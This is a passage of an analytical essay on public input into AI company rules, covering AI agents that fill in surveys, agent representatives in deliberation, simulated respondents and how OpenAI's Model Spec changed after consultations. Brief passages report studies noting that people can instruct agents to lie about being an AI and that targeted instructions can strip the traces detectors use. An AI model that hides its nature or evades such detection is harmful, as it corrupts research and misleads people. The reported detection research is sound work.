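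Software that fills in a whole survey unaided is a newer problem. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three commercial browser agents through their survey 90 times each. Google's Gemini agent completed none of the runs, Anthropic's Claude agent completed 35 and Perplexity's completed 28. When the survey included a request for human answers only, the Claude agent completed none of its 30 runs and Perplexity's completed seven. In 61 of the 63 completed surveys, the agent disclosed that it was an AI in response to a question on the form. A simple question is therefore a good filter for now, but it depends on how these products behave, and a participant who wants to cheat can tell an agent to lie.

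In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) used AI to generate answers to three real surveys. Existing text detectors easily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than guessing against agents that imitated a complete respondent. Combining traces of how a respondent behaves across the survey raised the chance of ranking a machine's response as more suspicious than a person's by an average of 14 percentage points over the best existing detector. But targeted instructions to the AI can remove individual traces, so this advantage may not last without further work.

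### Agents that a real person has instructed

Some researchers propose letting AI answer for people openly. It then matters a lot whether a real person has instructed the AI. The woman who takes lithium could tell an agent that assistants should remember her medication but never mention it in front of others, then read what the agent said for her and correct it. No real person instructs or corrects a simulated 52-year-old woman from Ohio with a chronic illness, so only a comparison with real women's answers would reveal the simulation's mistakes.

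Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested instructed agents with 746 Americans. Each person went through three processes in random order, each on a different kind of AI safety question, and each process ended with a budget divided among four priorities. For AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data.

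In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other people, while another AI system drafted the policy. With an agent representative, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then debated in her place. In the single-AI process, one model interviewed her, read four interviews with simulated people and wrote the policy alone.

People liked direct discussion best, with an average satisfaction of 7.6 out of 10 in the final comparison, against 6.9 for the agent representative and 6.1 for the single AI. The study's headline result is that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. But the study measured satisfaction in three ways, and the 68 per cent comes from only one of them. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's ratings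 vary.

| Measure | Agent above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction in the final comparison | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

People significantly preferred taking part themselves to having an agent do it for them on all three measures of satisfaction. The difference in fairness was small enough to be due to chance, which is a good result for agents, although it concerns only perceived fairness.

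Participants generally thought that their agents had represented them accurately and had said only things they would have said themselves. Accuracy explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion, so people seem to value something about taking part that a more accurate agent would not provide. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". Another felt that other agents had "steamrolled" hers.

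The participant was the only human in the study's "direct discussion", so the results are less relevant to deliberative polls than the phrase suggests. When asked to imagine a discussion with other people instead, participants split evenly between preferring that and preferring an agent, but the study did not compare the two in practice. Participants also joined a study about AI through an online panel, and those who had used AI before tended to be more satisfied, so the general public might like all three processes less.

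### Influence depends on the instructions

Before involving people, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 debates in which agents represented simulated people. They randomly varied the agents' instructions and measured how similar the final budget was to the one each simulated person had wanted. The similarity score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets on each priority. If a simulated person wants to divide the budget 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. These add up to 40, so the score is 80.

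Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, to cooperate less or to state their preferences as numbers. Exaggerating those numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Speaking later in the round also helped. Arguing analytically instead of through personal stories made no difference. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those built on Mistral Large had the least.

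So a woman who tells her agent to be brief and polite could lose ground to a neighbour who tells his to write at length and concede nothing. Some of these advantages are easy to remove, for instance with a word limit and a rotating order of speakers. Stubbornness is harder to regulate, because an agent that gives way too easily also fails the person it represents. In the study with real people, participants with less cooperative agents liked having an agent more. If everybody chooses a stubborn agent, nobody gains an advantage and the group may find it harder to agree. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation of this kind.

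Anthis and colleagues see agents as most useful where people can't easily take part, such as on technical subjects or on decisions that depend on information a company must keep private. This is reasonable for technical subjects but more doubtful for private information. A person who can't see the information can't judge whether her agent responded to it as she would have, so she loses her main way to correct the agent.

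People seldom correct what an AI agent says for them, even when they can. On *Habermolt*, a public website where agents deliberate for their users, only eight of the 91 people with agents had ever revised an opinion their agent submitted. The others may have had nothing to correct, but the agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with the same four words. On a scale where 1 means identical, opinions written from memory had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for those written after an interview on the topic. However, only 33 opinions followed an interview, and the people who agreed to one may have had more distinctive views. Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

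If an agent has interviewed a woman about energy policy and then speaks for her on chatbot memory, it is in practice close to simulating her, because although she is a real user, she has given it no instruction on that subject. The safest rule would be for an agent to speak only on subjects its user has discussed with it, even though agents would then save much less time than they are supposed to.

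### People whom nobody instructed

Simulated people are the cheapest participants, but they are easily satisfied. Anthis and colleagues first had agents representing simulated people write policies on groups of AI agents working together. The agents agreed at the earliest opportunity in all 1,000 debates, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the text. The researchers then switched to budgets because money for one priority has to come from another. If a company tested a statement such as "assistants should respect privacy" on simulated people, they would probably all approve.

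AI-simulated respondents have matched real opinion poorly. Jang and colleagues asked 640 simulated Koreans eight policy questions from two national surveys. Within groups such as women or people over 60, the share choosing a given answer differed from the real share by 29 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons where one real group supported an answer more than another did, the simulated groups showed the same order in 49 and the opposite order in 51. Telling the model a person's age, sex, education and region reduced the overall error from 41 points to 30, but adding a life story did not reduce it further. Simulated answers also varied much less within groups. Two real Koreans of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same first and second answers at most 8 per cent of the time, while two simulated ones did so nearly half the time.

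The hardest test used a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which a panel of South Koreans considered whether the country should resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the poll's first survey. They gave the agents summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side, for the real panel and for agents built on two of the six models.

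| Stage | Real panel | GPT-6-luna | Qwen-3.8-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 69.5% | 89.0% |
| After reading the arguments | 59.3% | 63.3% | 61.4% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 45.0% | 43.0% |

The real panel's views hardly changed during its discussions, and it recommended resuming construction. The simulated panel ended with a majority for stopping with each of the six models, so a company that had relied on the simulation would have reported the wrong result.

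Jang and colleagues also ran a version in which each agent saw only its own earlier remarks, which served as a control, like the control group in a deliberative poll. Final support differed from that in the debates by at most nine points, so much of the apparent persuasion did not depend on other agents' arguments. In another test, they gave agents an argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. When the argument was attributed to the agent itself, between 81 and 93 per cent changed sides. Agents changed sides less often when it was attributed to another participant than when no source was given.

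The agents were at a disadvantage because they were given only each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, while the real panel also had three days with experts and moderators. An agent that had interviewed its person about nuclear power might have done much better. When Jang and colleagues gave the agents their respondents' actual answers to the first survey, the final results came closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents stayed on the side they had been given.

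Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing groups of five AI agents with citizens' assemblies on 12 subjects. The study covers 1,980 runs, including a third without discussion as a baseline. The agents' discussions were about as good as human ones on an automated score for reasons, respect and engagement. But before any discussion, the agents' answers differed from one another only about a third as much as people's did. Discussion brought people's views closer together by about 6 per cent and moved the agents' views apart by roughly 4 to 6 per cent. The lack of variety in the agents' initial answers is the more important finding, since both of these changes are small.

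Flechtner also measured whether a group reasons consistently, meaning that people who agree on the considerations tend to agree on what to do. For each pair of participants, the index uses two correlations, one between their views on the considerations and one between their policy preferences. The index is 1 minus twice the average difference between these correlations, so a pair with correlations of 0.7 and 0.5 would score 0.6. Discussion raised the index by about 0.10 in the human assemblies. The agents gained about 0.03 when their instructions spelled out the ideals of deliberation, but the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. In a small pilot, giving agents contrasting values from real survey answers made their views more varied than people's but did not make their reasoning more consistent.

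On this basis, Flechtner criticises both AI representatives and the method of Fish and colleagues, which uses a model to predict what people would think of new statements. The criticism is fair for agents that weigh arguments on someone's behalf. It is weaker against Fish and colleagues' slates, because predicting a person's rating from their own words and earlier ratings is different from inventing an opinion for them. Fish and colleagues also tested their predictions against real ratings, and the people concerned can still vote on the result.

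Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to generate arguments rather than measure opinion. Their agents roughly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave during a debate, and most gave reasons for both sides. Nobody has checked whether real people would give the same reasons. A company could still have agents draft objections to a rule on health memory, add them to the briefing for a deliberative poll and ask the human participants what is missing.

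## What companies did with the answers

Someone at the company has to decide how to use people's answers, whether they are given in person or through an agent. A company that later makes a popular change has good reason to credit the public, even if the change had another cause. For example, a survey might show that people want assistants to ask before storing medical details, and the next version might do so, but the company's lawyers may have demanded the change months earlier. To judge whether the public influenced a company, a reader needs to know what the company promised beforehand, what it published, what it changed, and whether it would have made the change anyway.

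### OpenAI's promise to respond

OpenAI agreed to be what the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* calls a "committed audience" for the wiki-survey of June 2023. This meant joining a discussion with participants, and considering the report and responding to it. OpenAI met the first commitment by talking with six participants. It could have met the second with a letter rejecting everything in the report, though the letter would have had to give reasons, which most consultations don't do.

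The report's six recommendations were that OpenAI monitor the effects of its models after release, create tests for overreliance, show that it enforces its usage rules, share data on how people use its models, invest in public understanding, and give power to new forums for public input. The Project's summary contains no reply from OpenAI, but it probably went online before OpenAI could have written one, and OpenAI may have replied elsewhere.

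OpenAI has since run a large public survey, but not necessarily because of the recommendation about forums. It had announced its grant programme a month before the wiki-survey began, so it was already interested in public input. A new test for overreliance would be slightly better evidence that the participants influenced the company, since that worry topped their own list, although OpenAI's staff could have thought of it too.

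### What followed the grants

OpenAI said at the outset that its grant teams' experiments would not bind it, and it followed them mainly with more consultation. In its 2024 account of the programme, it announced a team that would build a system for collecting public input on model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI wrote that early insights from the pilots "directly informed some modifications" to the Model Spec. Outsiders can't check this claim, because OpenAI didn't identify the modifications and also credited feedback on the first version, its own research and experience with real users.

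The grants seem to have had less effect on how OpenAI asks the public for its views. In its 2025 survey, each participant ranked answers alone and OpenAI's staff made the decisions, so the survey did not meet the company's 2023 definition of a democratic process. OpenAI acknowledged part of this shortfall when it listed more time for deliberation among the improvements needed.

### The Model Spec before and after the 2025 survey

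OpenAI's reviewers weighed the public's preferences alongside safety policy, practical constraints and changes "already in flight" when they decided which changes suggested by the 2025 survey to adopt. Some adopted proposals may therefore have matched existing plans.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the same three, but it relies on the same OpenAI post, so it isn't independent confirmation. The Model Spec itself is a better check, and the table compares the versions dated 11 April (OpenAI, 2025) and 27 October (OpenAI, 2025).

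| Subject | What came out of the survey | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Participants and the Spec often disagreed about political content | Allowed, including for or against a named politician | Allowed, in clearer words |
| Political content tailored to a person or group | Many participants wanted more of it | Barred if designed to manipulate | Barred in the same words |
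| Erotica | A large share of participants wanted it for consenting adults | Barred, with exceptions such as creative work | Barred, with nearly the same exceptions |
| Indirect signs of suicidal intent | A researcher inferred that people would want a response to them | Absent from the rule on self-harm | The assistant should respond as supportively as to an explicit statement |
| Criticism of pseudoscience | Participants and the Spec often disagreed | Absent from the rule on hateful content | A new example in which the assistant criticises "conversion therapy" |

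### An adopted change

According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI's Spec used to allow "general persuasive political content", as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. After the survey, OpenAI allowed political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and added that this applies whatever the topic, including a specific politician, party or campaign. This would cover, for example, a speech at a public meeting in favour of a rent-control measure. The October Spec contains almost exactly this wording, so OpenAI kept its promise to publish the change.

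OpenAI's April version already allowed content that "supports or criticizes a specific politician, party, or campaign". OwnYourAI's comparison omits this clause from its quotation, which makes it look as if OpenAI began to allow speeches about particular politicians only in October. Both versions also include the same example, in which the assistant agrees to write a speech for a candidate. Under the written rules, the socialist would have got his speech in either month.

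The new wording makes clear that "general" describes the audience, whereas before it could also have described the content. OpenAI distinguished between clarifications, where participants wanted what it had already intended, and changes of principle, where they wanted something else. This revision was a clarification. The survey may well have influenced the text by showing OpenAI that its sentence was confusing, but the public did not change the boundary itself.

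### A declined change

Many participants favoured more tailored political content, although they wouldn't necessarily approve of something as manipulative as a letter that plays on a neighbour's fear of eviction to win her vote. OpenAI declined to loosen its prohibition because of the risk that somebody would target voters individually on a large scale, and the wording was the same in October as in April.

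The reason is a good one, because a participant who judges a single letter has no cause to think about a campaign that sends a million of them, each aimed at a different weakness. The concern also predates the results, since the April Spec already described OpenAI's approach to targeted persuasion as cautious. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* explains that its rules for customers bar individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one before it goes out.

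But participants had not considered the wider social effects of the preferences OpenAI accepted, either. The company could have explained the danger of mass targeting to the same people and asked them again. OpenAI could have claimed public support for its refusal if most had changed their minds. Otherwise, it would have been openly overruling an informed majority, which might still have been right.

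OpenAI's edit to its political example seems to reflect a general change in how its models refuse requests, rather than a concession to the survey's participants. In April, the example answer to a request for a letter exploiting a neighbour's insecurities was a flat refusal. In October, the assistant still refused but offered to draft a persuasive letter that wasn't personally targeted. OpenAI made similar edits to its examples about song lyrics and bombs.

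OpenAI had also said that public input was less likely to change rules with more authority, especially those at what it then called the platform level, which users cannot override. In April, the rules on targeted political content and erotica were at that level. Much of the disagreement in the survey therefore concerned rules that OpenAI was especially reluctant to change.

### Changes with more than one possible cause

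OpenAI deferred the change on erotica because it needed more research and product work to make it responsibly. The company had already wanted to make the change in some form. In the April Spec, OpenAI said that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first version came out in May 2024, and that it was exploring one. If the company eventually lifts the ban, the survey will be at most one of several causes.

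The new text on suicidal intent matches the survey more closely. By October the Spec required the assistant to respond to indirect signs, as OpenAI's researcher had inferred people would want. In one of its examples, a user who has lost his job and can't pay his rent asks where to buy rope, and the assistant responds to the possible danger instead of naming a shop. The timing also fits, but in the same period OpenAI widened the rule's title from self-harm to "self-harm, delusions, or mania". Delusions and mania have no obvious connection to the survey, so OpenAI's other work on mental health may have produced the whole revision.

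The new example about conversion therapy also matches the survey results, since participants and the Spec had often disagreed about criticism of pseudoscience. In the example, the assistant condemns the practice without attacking any religion or group, and refusing to write the criticism counts as a mistake. Neither match proves that the survey caused the change. OpenAI could show whether it did by listing, with each revision, the proposal it came from and the date staff first suggested it.

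### A changed document is not yet a changed assistant

Even a revision that clearly came from the public may reach users late or not at all. In its 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it usually writes the document zero to three months ahead of what its models do, and that training may lag behind. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their makers' published rules, reports that "significant gaps remain" even though developers promise compliance. OpenAI has since released its own tests of how well its models follow the Spec. These tests could show whether an assistant's behaviour changed with the wording, but not why OpenAI changed the wording.

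OpenAI said in 2026 that it had made many changes to its rules because of public feedback, which it received through feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input. Staff from several departments give final approval. This process probably improves the rules, but it also means that a single revision can have a dozen authors and several causes.

The woman who takes lithium faces a more basic problem because the Spec describes how the model should behave, while memory is partly a feature of the surrounding product, which OpenAI lists separately. She could persuade OpenAI to rewrite every sentence about privacy in the Spec without changing what ChatGPT stores by default. So a consultation that only changes the Spec can more easily affect how an assistant talks about her medication than whether it keeps a record of it.

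### Meta, Anthropic and the industry-wide forum

The full tables from Meta's 2023 forum show what participants wanted but not what Meta's engineers did in response. Meta may have described that elsewhere.

Some changes would be better evidence of the forum's influence than others. Letting users see and delete what Meta's assistant remembers would match the forum's results, but Meta might do so anyway, because European data-protection law already gives people a right to have personal data erased and rival products offer similar controls. The forum would be a more plausible cause if Meta made standard answers the default and used personal data only on request, because that would go against the interests of a company that depends on advertising.

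Public input is easier to trace to a product in Anthropic's case. When the company released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights, taken from its Collective Constitutional AI project, to the principles it trains Claude on. However, this was only one principle, and Anthropic chose which one to take.

The companies in the 2025 industry-wide forum have made vaguer statements. Stanford CDDRL quotes Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of Cohere, which builds AI for businesses, as saying that participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", namely security, privacy and safeguards. If so, those views confirmed what Cohere was already doing rather than changing it. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, said that technology serves people better when it is grounded in their feedback, and that the forum showed how companies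 and researchers can work together.

Neither of them named a product that their company would change. The announcement contains no statement from Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal or DoorDash and no commitment to adopt any result, though any of the six companies may have said more elsewhere. A full briefing is available on request. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said that a second forum later in 2026 would include more companies and have a broader scope. The companies could state before that forum what they would do with the results.

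### What 80 per cent agreement can mean

A company can also point to public agreement with its existing rules, rather than to changes it made. OpenAI's participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time with a model that ranked answers according to the Spec. If the public already likes the rules, leaving them unchanged doesn't show that the company ignored anyone. But the 80 per cent figure has at least three possible explanations.

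The most flattering interpretation is that the Spec is sound. OpenAI deliberately chose debatable prompts, and the principles most people agreed on, such as honesty, matter in nearly every conversation.

Another is that many of the comparisons were easy. Even when a prompt is controversial, one answer can be plainly worse than another, for example because it ignores half the question. Suppose 60 per cent of the comparisons were like this, and people agreed with the ranking model on 95 per cent of them but on only 57.5 per cent of the hard ones, which is not much better than chance. The average would still be 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 57.5 = 80 per cent. A company that wants to know whether its rules are right should look at the hard comparisons separately.

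Participants may also have settled for the answers they were offered. They didn't need to read the Spec, so they couldn't have deferred to it, but they could rank only the four answers they were given. Suppose all four replies to the frightened man with the biopsy report began with sympathy and then gave the survival rate. A participant who wanted the assistant to ask first how much he wanted to know could write that in her reasons or add it as a criterion, but her ranking couldn't show it, and the 80 per cent figure comes from the rankings alone. People who use ChatGPT every day may also have come to think its usual way of answering is the right one.

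OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations with two fairly easy tests. It could have the same model rank the same answers according to a rival document that reversed some of the Spec's contested rules. If participants agreed with the rival rankings 78 per cent of the time, the 80 per cent figure would be almost no evidence that they supported those rules. It could also let some participants write the answer they wanted before seeing any others, and then check how often that answer was missing from the four candidates.

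### A record that would show influence

To show convincingly how it used the answers, a company would record the rule it intended to adopt before the consultation. Afterwards it would publish the results, the changes it proposed based on them, and its reason for accepting or rejecting each one. It would also show participants the proposed wording, which OpenAI did not do in 2025, and ask whether the wording expressed what they had meant.

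Even with such a record, the public could get credit for a change that staff would have made anyway. A company could use a control group to check for this. Suppose it has 20 undecided rules about personalisation. It writes down its planned version of each and surveys the public on all 20. An outside organisation then gives the staff the results for only ten, chosen at random, and withholds the rest until the staff have finished.

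Suppose also that the company's draft conflicts with the public's answer on six rules in each half. If the staff adopt the public's answer on four of the six they were told about and one of the six they weren't, the survey probably influenced about three rules. With so few rules, a smaller difference could be due to chance, so the company would have to repeat the exercise or include more rules. It should also leave out urgent safety issues, since nobody should withhold evidence that an assistant is hurting people.

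The last step is to test the assistant itself by comparing a model changed on the public's advice with an unchanged one, as OpenAI had in mind for its 2023 grants. Participants could judge the two models without knowing which was which. The woman who takes lithium, for example, could mention her medication to both and, three months later, ask each to plan a hiking holiday.
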